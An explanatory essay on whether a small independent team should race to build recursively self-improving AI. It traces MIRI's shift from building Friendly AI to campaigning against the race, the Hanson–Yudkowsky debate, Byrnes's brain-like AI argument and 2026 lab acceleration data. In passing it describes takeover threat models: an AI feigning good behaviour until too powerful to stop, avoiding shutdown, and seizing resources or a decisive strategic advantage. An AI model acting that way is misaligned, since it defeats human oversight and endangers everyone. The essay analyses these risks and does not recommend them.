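# Should a small independent group try to be first to build recursively self-improving AI?

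## What does it mean to be first to build self-improving AI?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, including its own successors, so that each gain speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". Since about 2000 some researchers have concluded that if someone is going to build such a system anyway, a small and careful team should do it before a military or a large company does. The question was hypothetical for most of that time, but in 2026 several of the largest AI companies say they are approaching self-improving AI.

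ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that the leading companies define self-improving AI differently, so what counts as being first depends on the definition. Some companies count any contribution by AI to the improvement of AI models, and others count only AI that does the work fully autonomously. The looser definition was met some time ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Nobody has yet built a system that meets the stricter definition, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses in *When AI builds itself*. It describes a system that can design and develop its own successor without people. The argument about a small team concerns the stricter definition, because people would stop setting the pace of development only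 if such a system were built.

### The feedback loop

In rough outline, the loop starts when an AI company has a model that can write code and operate a computer. The company uses many copies of it to do its own research. They write the programs that train new models, run experiments on small test models and read the results. Some experiments lead to improvements, such as faster training code, which the company uses in building its next model. That model is either better at research than the last one or cheaper to run, which lets the company run more copies. Either way, the next round of research goes faster.

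In the years around 2000, people tended to imagine a "seed AI", a single early program that would improve itself until it far exceeded its makers. More than twenty years ago, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would prove mathematically which changes to its own code would make it more intelligent, and then make them. Such proofs are very hard to construct, as Schlak (2026) explains in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* Today's loop instead involves a whole company and its data centres. It needs compute, meaning the processing power to train models, run them and test ideas for better ones.

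Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether research speeds up faster than improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months to develop and each new generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation took the same amount of work, the second would take six months, the third would take three, and the whole endless series would fit into two years. But improvements usually get harder to find. If each generation needs twice as much work as the one before, the extra work cancels the extra speed and every generation takes twelve months. If each needs three times as much, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, and progress keeps slowing. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which of these cases is closest to the truth.

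The work people still do is a second limit on how much AI can speed up research. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, research as a whole would go only ten times faster. This is Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

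The case for expecting a large acceleration anyway rests on how quickly AI labour grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the compute available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends multiply AI research labour by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI labour ever equalled human labour and the trends held, the combined total would be about thirteen times larger a year later. How much progress this extra effort produced would depend on how much harder the problems became and how much slow experiments delayed the work.

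### Assistance, bounded tasks and the full loop

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected a gradual path in which AI first speeds researchers up, then takes over parts of their work, and finally runs complete research cycles. Many of the most striking results come from AI improving AI within a fixed task that has an automatic score. It helps to consider this situation separately when judging claims about self-improvement.

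When AI only assists, people decide what to do and AI does parts of it faster. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that this guess was also somewhat too high.

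On a bounded task with a score, AI can try one change after another and keep whatever raises the score, without waiting for a person's opinion. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

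Anthropic has also tried this on a more open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of a performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule. The winning method also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. A high score on a bounded task is real progress on that task but may not be much progress on anything else.

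In the full loop, AI would also choose the questions, decide which results to believe, train its successor and start again. No system can yet produce a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that people still decide which part of an AI system to improve, and that AI is still too poor a judge of its own results. Yang considers the second problem the real gap, which seems right because the bounded results depended so much on a scoring rule that people supplied. If AI cannot tell good changes from bad ones, the loop may stop after its first round.

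### How far the loop has come by December 2026

The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have moved well beyond using AI for simple assistance. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Claude led about 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. To "lead" means to complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

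An obvious weakness of the method is that it relies on Claude's own judgment. Anthropic drew up about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff did them, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how automated they were. The exact figure of 26% is therefore not very reliable, but this weakness is less likely to explain the rise from under 1% in half a year.

OpenAI reports a similar trend. Before June 2026, the AI agents in its research division ran for fewer hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day, according to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026). (An agent's day is not equivalent to a researcher's, so this does not mean that research goes four times faster.) An OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with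 people directing the experiments, according to Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI also says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

All of these figures come from companies describing themselves. The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the rate on Anthropic's own index of capabilities was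 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning. The redactions matter most for judging what might slow the self-improvement loop. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz (2026) notes with regret in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

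People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published on November 30, 2026. There are signs that judgement is shifting to AI too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. In November 2025 its best model proposed a better step than the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 this had risen to 64%. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong, the test is weak evidence of who has better judgement overall, but it does show the models improving.

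Forecasts for the full loop vary widely. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In July 2026, the computer scientist Jeff Clune gave the full loop a chance of about 10% within two years and 50% within five, though he has an incentive to sound optimistic because he co-founded a company to build self-improving AI.

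### Why it might matter who is first

Being first to a new technology often gives only a temporary advantage. Self-improving AI might be different because it could lead to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Takeoff may be fast or slow, and it may happen within one project or across many.

A fast takeoff inside one project could turn a small lead into a large one. If two projects are six months apart and advance at the same steady pace, the gap stays at six months. But if the leader's AI starts improving itself and research goes ten times faster, the leader will make five years of progress at the old pace in the six months the other project needs to reach the same point. If the leader could also turn that knowledge into power, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals if it chose to. This example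 assumes that the second project does not copy, buy or steal the leader's findings, and that nothing else holds the leader back.

A lead is only worth having if the system does what its makers want. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or people generally, intend, and self-improvement makes it harder to check. AISI observes that as AI does more of the research, each generation shapes the next more. Small faults could therefore grow from one generation to the next while people understand them less and less. According to The Decoder, Anthropic is least certain about a few things, including whether anyone can solve alignment under full recursive self-improvement. A careful team that came first would need to avoid two separate dangers listed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*: a misaligned AI might overpower humanity, or the people who control a superintelligence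 might use it to take over.

The rest of the world may not notice when someone first builds self-improving AI. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public view.

### Who is in the race, and what counts as small

The frontier labs are the front runners. Field and colleagues counted five for 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their attitudes differ. OpenAI says that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, while Elon Musk said of xAI's models in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop". *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, October 2026) covers a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI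 even as they warn of its dangers.

Newer and smaller organisations have joined them. Clune's company, Recursive Superintelligence, exists for this purpose, and the Japanese research organisation Sakana AI has opened a laboratory for it, as *RSI Is the New AGI* reports. A government could also compete, either by running its own project or by taking control of a company's.

A small independent group here means a team of tens of people that sets its own goals and that no state or large company controls. The definition leaves out money because "small" companies in this field are no longer poor. Recursive Superintelligence raised more than $650 million in venture capital within a few months. That is a huge sum for a research charity but very little compared with Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) described in June as worth almost $1 trillion.

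Headcount is also becoming a poor guide to how much a group can do. Anthropic thinks a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee directs many AI agents. Somebody has to pay for the compute those agents use. A team of thirty with several hundred million dollars from investors is small by this definition, but it is independent only while the investors let it choose its own goals.

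## Why did some researchers want a small, careful team to be first?

The case for a small team comes mainly from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its mission was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant that the AI would reliably stay benevolent as it improved itself.

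At first the founders mostly wanted to build smarter-than-human AI quickly. As MIRI later explained, they assumed it would also be more moral than humans, so the sooner someone built it the better. Yudkowsky gave up this assumption over the next three years and concluded that somebody would have to make the AI benevolent on purpose.

### The argument

Yudkowsky and his colleagues developed the argument in several works between 2001 and 2013. Put in order, it runs:

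1. Someone will build self-improving AI, whether or not any particular group refuses to.
2. The first such system will decide the outcome for everyone, because it will improve too fast for others to catch up or step in.
3. By default it will not be Friendly. Its makers have to solve a hard technical problem first.
4. Most of the people trying to build it will not take enough care to solve that problem.
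5. A small team can get there before them, because good ideas matter more than money or computers.
6. So a small, careful team should build it first.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, if everyone could agree not to build the system, nobody would have to race, and if a later system could correct the first one's mistakes, there would be no special reason to be first.

### Why someone would build it anyway

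In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called on humanity to give up the most dangerous new technologies. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, replied that talk of what "we" should give up assumed "a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess". He argued that even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, computers would keep getting cheaper. AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and eventually of a lone hacker in a basement. The ban would mainly put people who cared less about safety in the lead. He suggested that anyone who disagreed should first rid the world of nuclear weapons, as a test case.

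He did not expect much from regulation either. He thought legislators would prefer rules that sound strict, such as unbreakable laws of robotics, which would not work on a mind that can rewrite itself. Even a good theory would be hard to enforce. Programmers can obey a law requiring well-organised code by writing code that looks organised, without understanding what good organisation is, and he thought the same was true of Friendliness.

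Cheaper computing was another reason to hurry. Yudkowsky reasoned that more computing power lets less brilliant researchers build an AI but does not make it easier to understand how to make one Friendly. Each year of delay would therefore increase the number of people able to build a dangerous AI without making a safe one any easier to build. He thought the best policy was to choose the technology one wanted and speed it up. Even a handful of people can do that, and their first contribution helps a little, whereas a campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass one.

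Events have supported the premise better than the reasoning behind it. Several companies are now openly trying to build self-improving AI. But lone hackers still can't build the most capable systems, which depend on huge data centres that only a few companies can afford. That should make a ban easier to police than Yudkowsky expected in 2001.

### Why the first system would matter most

Yudkowsky's default case was a single seed AI that improves itself to superintelligence very quickly. He thought this outcome was the most likely and had the highest stakes. Such a system would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

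*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, drafted 2006, published 2008) describes how an AI might get physical power. The AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made DNA and proteins from commercial laboratories, and uses them to build molecular machines that build better machines. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week, and presented it as only one imaginable path. AI has since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, and the fact that nothing like this has followed is weak evidence against the scenario, because he was imagining a general intelligence that thinks a million times faster than a person.

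In the same chapter he named the underlying idea the first-mover effect, meaning that the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. He gave the example of humans, who are very close to chimpanzees in evolutionary terms but got all the technology because they reached the threshold slightly earlier.

Yudkowsky conceded that he had no precise theory that would prove a sharp jump in intelligence. His fallback was an argument about which mistake is worse. People who prepare for a sharp jump that never comes have lost little, he thought, and can switch to another plan. People who prepare for slow growth and are wrong may lose everything. This is a good reason to do safety research early. It is a weaker reason to enter a race, because another competitor may do harm if progress turns out to be gradual. (Whether one project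 could pull so far ahead of the rest was also the subject of a long debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the former an economist.)

### Why the default was not Friendly

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, expected the harm from AI to come from indifference, and dismissed the idea of a robot rebellion. More energy and materials would help a superintelligent AI reach almost any goal, and people need those same resources to live. The AI might also behave well until it was too powerful for anyone to stop, because an early shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal.

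According to Yudkowsky, people find this hard to believe because the only powerful minds they have met are human, so they imagine an AI as a kind of person. But the range of possible minds is vastly larger than the range of human ones, and he wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a human and a petunia.

The makers would therefore have to give the system benevolent goals that would survive perhaps a million changes the AI made to its own code. Yudkowsky and colleagues saw one reason for optimism in the idea that a benevolent AI should want to stay benevolent. They compared it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill if he knew it would make him want to kill people. The hard part is giving the AI the right goals at the start, because human values are much more complicated than people realize.

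In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that even an all-out project would spend at most a tenth as much programming effort on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careless rival would not be much faster. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that people could produce AI by a process like evolution, without designing it. Friendliness would then take up most of the work, and any project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity in that world might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. Modern AI seems closer to this exception than to his main case, since companies train their models with enormous amounts of compute and do not design them piece by piece.

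### Why the others would not be careful enough

Yudkowsky thought the greatest danger was that people would conclude too early that they understood AI. He considered researchers a threat if they had a vague but confident belief that their program would turn out well, but not if they realised they did not know how to make an AI Friendly.

Yudkowsky had held such a belief himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw that they would have been fatal if they had worked. He thought other researchers were making the same mistake. They often told him that a project that slowed down for safety would lose to those that didn't. He suspected they could vividly imagine a rival beating them but could not really imagine their own work killing six billion people.

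A careful group could in principle give its safety research to the leading project instead of building AI itself. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records a 2013 discussion of this option between Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, Yudkowsky, and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser. Yudkowsky said that he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its system safe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) He said the builders would have to work with safety in mind from the beginning. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers structure quite differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about its behavior.

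Two others at the meeting were not persuaded. Jacob Steinhardt said it was a matter of degree, because the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a project they can add it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained learned components that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky agreed that such components could be acceptable for tasks like vision. He worried about the parts of a system that set its policy and modify the system itself, because an error there could permanently change its goals.

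If Steinhardt was right, a small group can do a lot of good without building anything, because its findings can help whoever is in front, but if Yudkowsky was right, the group has to be the builder or work very closely with the builder. Muehlhauser said the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", and the frontier labs have since taken roughly that route. They add much of their safety training after a model has already learned most of what it knows, and nobody has yet shown whether training for safety this late can work for a superintelligence.

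### Why a few people might be enough

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place. A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large group, such as voters or countries, to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so a single defector can ruin it. Speeding up a good technology is local, slowing down a bad one is majoritarian, and stopping one completely tends to be unanimous. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

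Which strategies can work depends on how much damage one bad AI can do. If the damage is limited, it is enough for most projects to be safe, and laws that make researchers report their safety methods could help a great deal. But if any single bad AI can cause a global catastrophe that good AIs cannot prevent, every project everywhere has to be safe. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs turns up sooner or later.

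Because of the first-mover effect, the first superintelligence could stop the dangerous ones that would have come after it. Someone would then have to get Friendly AI right only once, although it would have to be on the first try and before anyone else builds a careless version. He called this "the difficult local scenario" and made it the centre of his strategy. This understandably appealed to a tiny institute with no political influence. But the classification is based on how many people must agree, not on how likely they are to succeed, so a task that ten people can attempt without permission may still be harder than getting a treaty signed.

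The plan also depended on ten people being able to win. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and an insight can come to a small group as easily as to a large one. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. If he was wrong and money mattered much more than researchers' intelligence, he said, safety would depend on how widely the AI community knew and accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. In that case, publishing such a theory and persuading others to accept it would be more useful than building the AI.

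Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that the institute was unlikely to be first. He wrote that it was one small group among many, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it was not first, he added, its work was unlikely to affect the future. The reply was that in that case "we're all doomed", which shows how much the plan depended on being first but does not answer Legg's doubt that the institute would be.

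### What a small team was supposed to do better

One claimed advantage of a small team was that a few people who trust one another can keep a discovery from reaching less careful projects. MIRI later adopted secrecy as a policy. In the discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee confirmed that the reason was fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding a team's mistakes, which is one of the main objections to trusting its judgment.

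Another reason was higher standards. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2010 paper, wrote in about 2011 that he would expect a well-run team to demand very strong proof of safety and to recognise its biases and the limits of its abilities. He thought one of the main purposes of organising such a team was to have people who "can actually stop and abandon a line of research" if they cannot show that it is safe. Shulman was describing a team that had everything else right, and did not claim that every small team would do this.

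The institute's phrase for stopping was "halt, melt, and catch fire", an old programmers' joke about an instruction that makes a computer destroy itself. Yudkowsky used it to describe his own reversal in 2002, when he told himself that he did not yet know how to build the system and had to stop trying. He added that being safer than the other projects is not enough. Even the most careful project can kill everyone if its design is unsafe.

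This standard does not fit easily with the argument for racing, which is that a careful team is better than its rivals. Yudkowsky was telling researchers to forget their rivals. Legg, by contrast, said that if somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he would rather it was one that would "only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's approach but came close to Legg's view, saying that a plan with a known 1% chance of success would be worth carrying out if disaster were otherwise 99.9% certain. On that view, the careful team may have to launch a system it does not trust when a reckless rival is about to finish, which would make its willingness to stop less valuable than Shulman hoped.

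### Was MIRI going to build it itself?

In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one. He summed up the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Two years later, in the conversation with Karnofsky, he left more room for others. He said civilisation was not handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it", but according to the transcript he also said the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement". He said another project could do it if its level of concern was far beyond anything he saw in the field.

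In 2025 people close to MIRI disagreed in public about how seriously to take such statements. A critic who had argued against the plan since 2004 called it a plan "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world". A researcher who had spent about a decade around MIRI's staff objected strongly. He remembered the strategy as nearly always being to make progress on alignment, build up a research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He saw "a huge enormous gulf between trying to take over the world" and advising whoever was going to build powerful AI anyway to use it to end the danger. A third participant, who had joined discussions at MIRI, recalled colleagues talking about drastic uses of AI, such as melting all the world's advanced computer chips, but said it was unclear how much of this MIRI expected to do itself. The critic then changed his wording to "a world-altering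 Friendly AI".

The critic seems right about the early years. The founding mission was to create the AI, and the 2011 video is hard to interpret any other way. But the institute's leaders did not all agree on this goal. When MIRI rewrote its bylaws in early 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser compromised by putting research, public awareness and advice first and allowing MIRI to build a smarter-than-human intelligence only "as necessary". Muehlhauser wrote that June that he hoped it would never be necessary, while Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a close equivalent, as the builder. There is less evidence for the years after 2013, partly because MIRI soon stopped publishing most of its work.

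### From building the AI to campaigning against it

The AI in the original plan was fully autonomous. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined that it might become something like an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do as they liked, but it would be physically impossible to kill or harm anyone without their consent. He insisted that the programmers would not be in charge. A mature Friendly AI would give their moral views no more weight than anyone else's, and it would decide for itself whether running the solar system was a good idea. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such a system should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

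This was also a reply to the charge that a small team had no right to decide the future. If the AI answered to all of humanity and not to its makers, it would matter much less who the makers were. But the reply held only if the team could actually build such an AI, which was an extremely ambitious goal.

Around 2014 or 2015, MIRI began to favour a more modest system, a "task AI" that carries out a limited job its operators choose. Its 2017 strategy update set out the new aim publicly. A careful project would build an AGI with the least ability needed to perform a "pivotal act", MIRI's term for an action that would end the period of greatest danger. Such a system is easier to make safe because its makers do not have to capture the whole of human values. But its operators stay in charge of it, so the earlier reply no longer works, and the question of whom to trust with the system becomes more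 serious. MIRI's description of the idea acknowledged an "ongoing moral hazard", meaning that the operators might be tempted to misuse the system for as long as they had it.

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. It had recently hired software engineers and started work that was closer to building real systems than its earlier mathematics. Two years later Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this research had "largely failed". A MIRI employee commenting on the 2025 appeal wrote that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

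MIRI stopped, as Shulman had said a good team would, and one participant in the 2025 dispute counted this as a success for Shulman's prediction. That deserves some credit, since few organisations announce that their main project has failed. But MIRI gave up a line of research that was not working, and it had no finished system to switch on. Stopping would have been much harder if it had built a powerful AI and a less careful rival were a few months behind.

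In 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its main effort in 2025 was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that if any group, even a small one with good intentions, builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI also published a draft of an international agreement to halt the race. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and still supported a small amount of alignment research.

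MIRI has therefore dropped the conclusion that a careful team should try to be first. It still believes that the first superintelligence would be decisive and by default deadly, but it no longer expects a careful team to solve the technical problem in time. It is now attempting the kind of strategy that Yudkowsky rejected in 2001, when he called giving up the technology "implausible to the point of impossibility". Governments could now monitor the large computing facilities that frontier AI needs, and MIRI's policy researchers have been studying how this might work. MIRI reports that its conversations with policymakers have become more productive, but concedes that world leaders are still a long way from coordinating a response.

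## Could a small team get there before richer rivals?

Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought a small, careful team could be first because they expected insights to matter more than money. Some of their readers doubted this. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a post on the LessWrong forum, questions why an organisation as small as MIRI should be likely to beat Google or the US Department of Defense. Yudkowsky had said in a 2011 debate with Hanson that, as far as he could tell, "what happens when the government tries to develop AI is nothing", though he allowed that this might change over the next few decades.

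The dispute is about what holds AI research back. If researchers are missing a few key ideas, the first group to find them could win with very little money. If progress depends on huge amounts of compute and thousands of small improvements, the richest groups will usually be ahead.

### Engelbart's head start

In November 2008 Robin Hanson asked his blog readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It makes tools that help it make better tools, and each round goes faster until the company could take over the world. Hanson wanted to know when such a plan would be reasonable, and he offered a real case to test readers' intuitions.

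In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think, including about how to build better computers. He then led a skilled team that built such tools and used them in its own work. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with videoconferencing, email and the linked text that the web later used. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone else. He planned to improve the tools that people use to improve other tools, though he never said that his team might take over the world.

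Engelbart's team didn't come close to pulling away from everyone else. *Friendly Teams* (Hanson, 2008) recounts that it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that it would have helped Engelbart much to travel forward in time and see a demonstration of modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson agreed that small teams have sometimes gained a lot of power suddenly, but he could not recall one that did it this way.

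This is only one case, and it is an imperfect test because the team lost its funding and nobody knows what it would have done with another twenty years. It is still useful because Engelbart had everything the argument for a small team depends on: the right idea, a capable group and a long head start.

### Was Engelbart's loop recursive enough?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Engelbart*, agreed that Engelbart's team would have failed if it had tried to outpace the rest of the world, but he thought the reason did not apply to AI. Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of the work. Suppose Engelbart expected cutting and pasting text to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%. The hard part of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain, and Engelbart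 could not change the brain.

Yudkowsky contrasted recursive self-improvement with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running the compiler on its own code may make it 50% faster, but only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements. An AI that worked out its own improvements could be different, since each improvement might also make it better at finding the next.

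Yudkowsky's second explanation, which is more troubling for a small AI team, was that most of the progress Engelbart's team used came from outside it. If a team creates 1% of the progress it relies on, making the team 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Engelbart also had to buy chips and electricity from companies whose methods he could not improve. Yudkowsky argued that to get far ahead of the rest of the world, a project has to bring as much as possible of what drives its progress in-house.

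Today's AI passes the first test much better than Engelbart's tools did, because it writes code and runs experiments. But a small team would do badly on the second. It would rent its chips, start from models trained by others and learn most of its methods from published papers. Even the largest labs depend on outsiders. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Still, a lab that trains its own frontier models and has them do much of its research keeps far more of the loop in-house than a team of thirty could. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, the labs might therefore get far ahead of everyone else, including the small team.

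### Byrnes's case for a small team

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has made the most detailed recent case that a small team could get there first. In 2025 he argued that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never become superintelligent. In his view, they get most of their ability by imitating human text, and companies make up for the abilities they lack with enormous amounts of compute and labour. He expects someone to discover a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain does.

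Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The cortex, the part he considers most important, looks like a single learning method repeated about a hundred million times. Yet people with this brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

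If he is right, the remaining steps could be remarkably cheap:

- **Compute:** He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run an AI with human-level ability at human speed. Training would take about a thousandth of the compute that companies used for their LLMs in 2022. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks.
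- **Labour:** Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a well-known scenario published in 2025, which by his reading puts millions of person-years between those two points.
- **Time:** He thinks the new approach could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps almost at once.

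A team of thirty could do thirty person-years of work in one year, so on these numbers it would have a real chance. But the count leaves out the work of finding the core idea and getting it to do something impressive, which Byrnes says is a lot. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do. He guesses that the new kind of AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years. A team cannot plan on having the crucial idea before everyone else, however careful it is.

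The low cost also helps every other small group. Byrnes expects that once people know how the new AI works, tens of thousands of groups will be able to train a superintelligence. A careful team would then have to beat many rivals it has never heard of, as well as the frontier labs. Byrnes does not recommend trying. He regards inventing the new kind of AI as part of the problem, and hopes that the people working on it keep failing until there is a much better plan for making it safe.

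In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Byrnes concludes that a new kind of AI might mature quickly, because the history of LLMs suggests that researchers get close to the best possible version of an idea fairly quickly. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, not counting the Transformer (the design that nearly all LLMs use) or a later correction to how companies set up their training runs. That is about 30% a year, far below the three- or fourfold yearly gains that others often cite. Byrnes calls this weak evidence and points out that he has never trained an LLM.

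One of Byrnes's own examples could equally support Hanson. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. The programmer Andrej Karpathy has since matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better training data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from better use of the chips. If so, the two largest factors came from chip makers and from people who patiently sorted through text, which looks a lot like the thousands of small contributions Hanson had in mind.

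Byrnes said in an early 2026 interview that LLMs have also gone further than he would have guessed, although he added that he had never held a firm view. He still doubts that they can keep building new concepts on top of other new concepts for years, as human civilisation has done. But METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that the pace of mathematical discovery has clearly picked up. This makes it harder to be confident that LLMs will stall before superintelligence, and if they do not stall, the cheap route may come too late to matter.

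### Would the labs get there first anyway?

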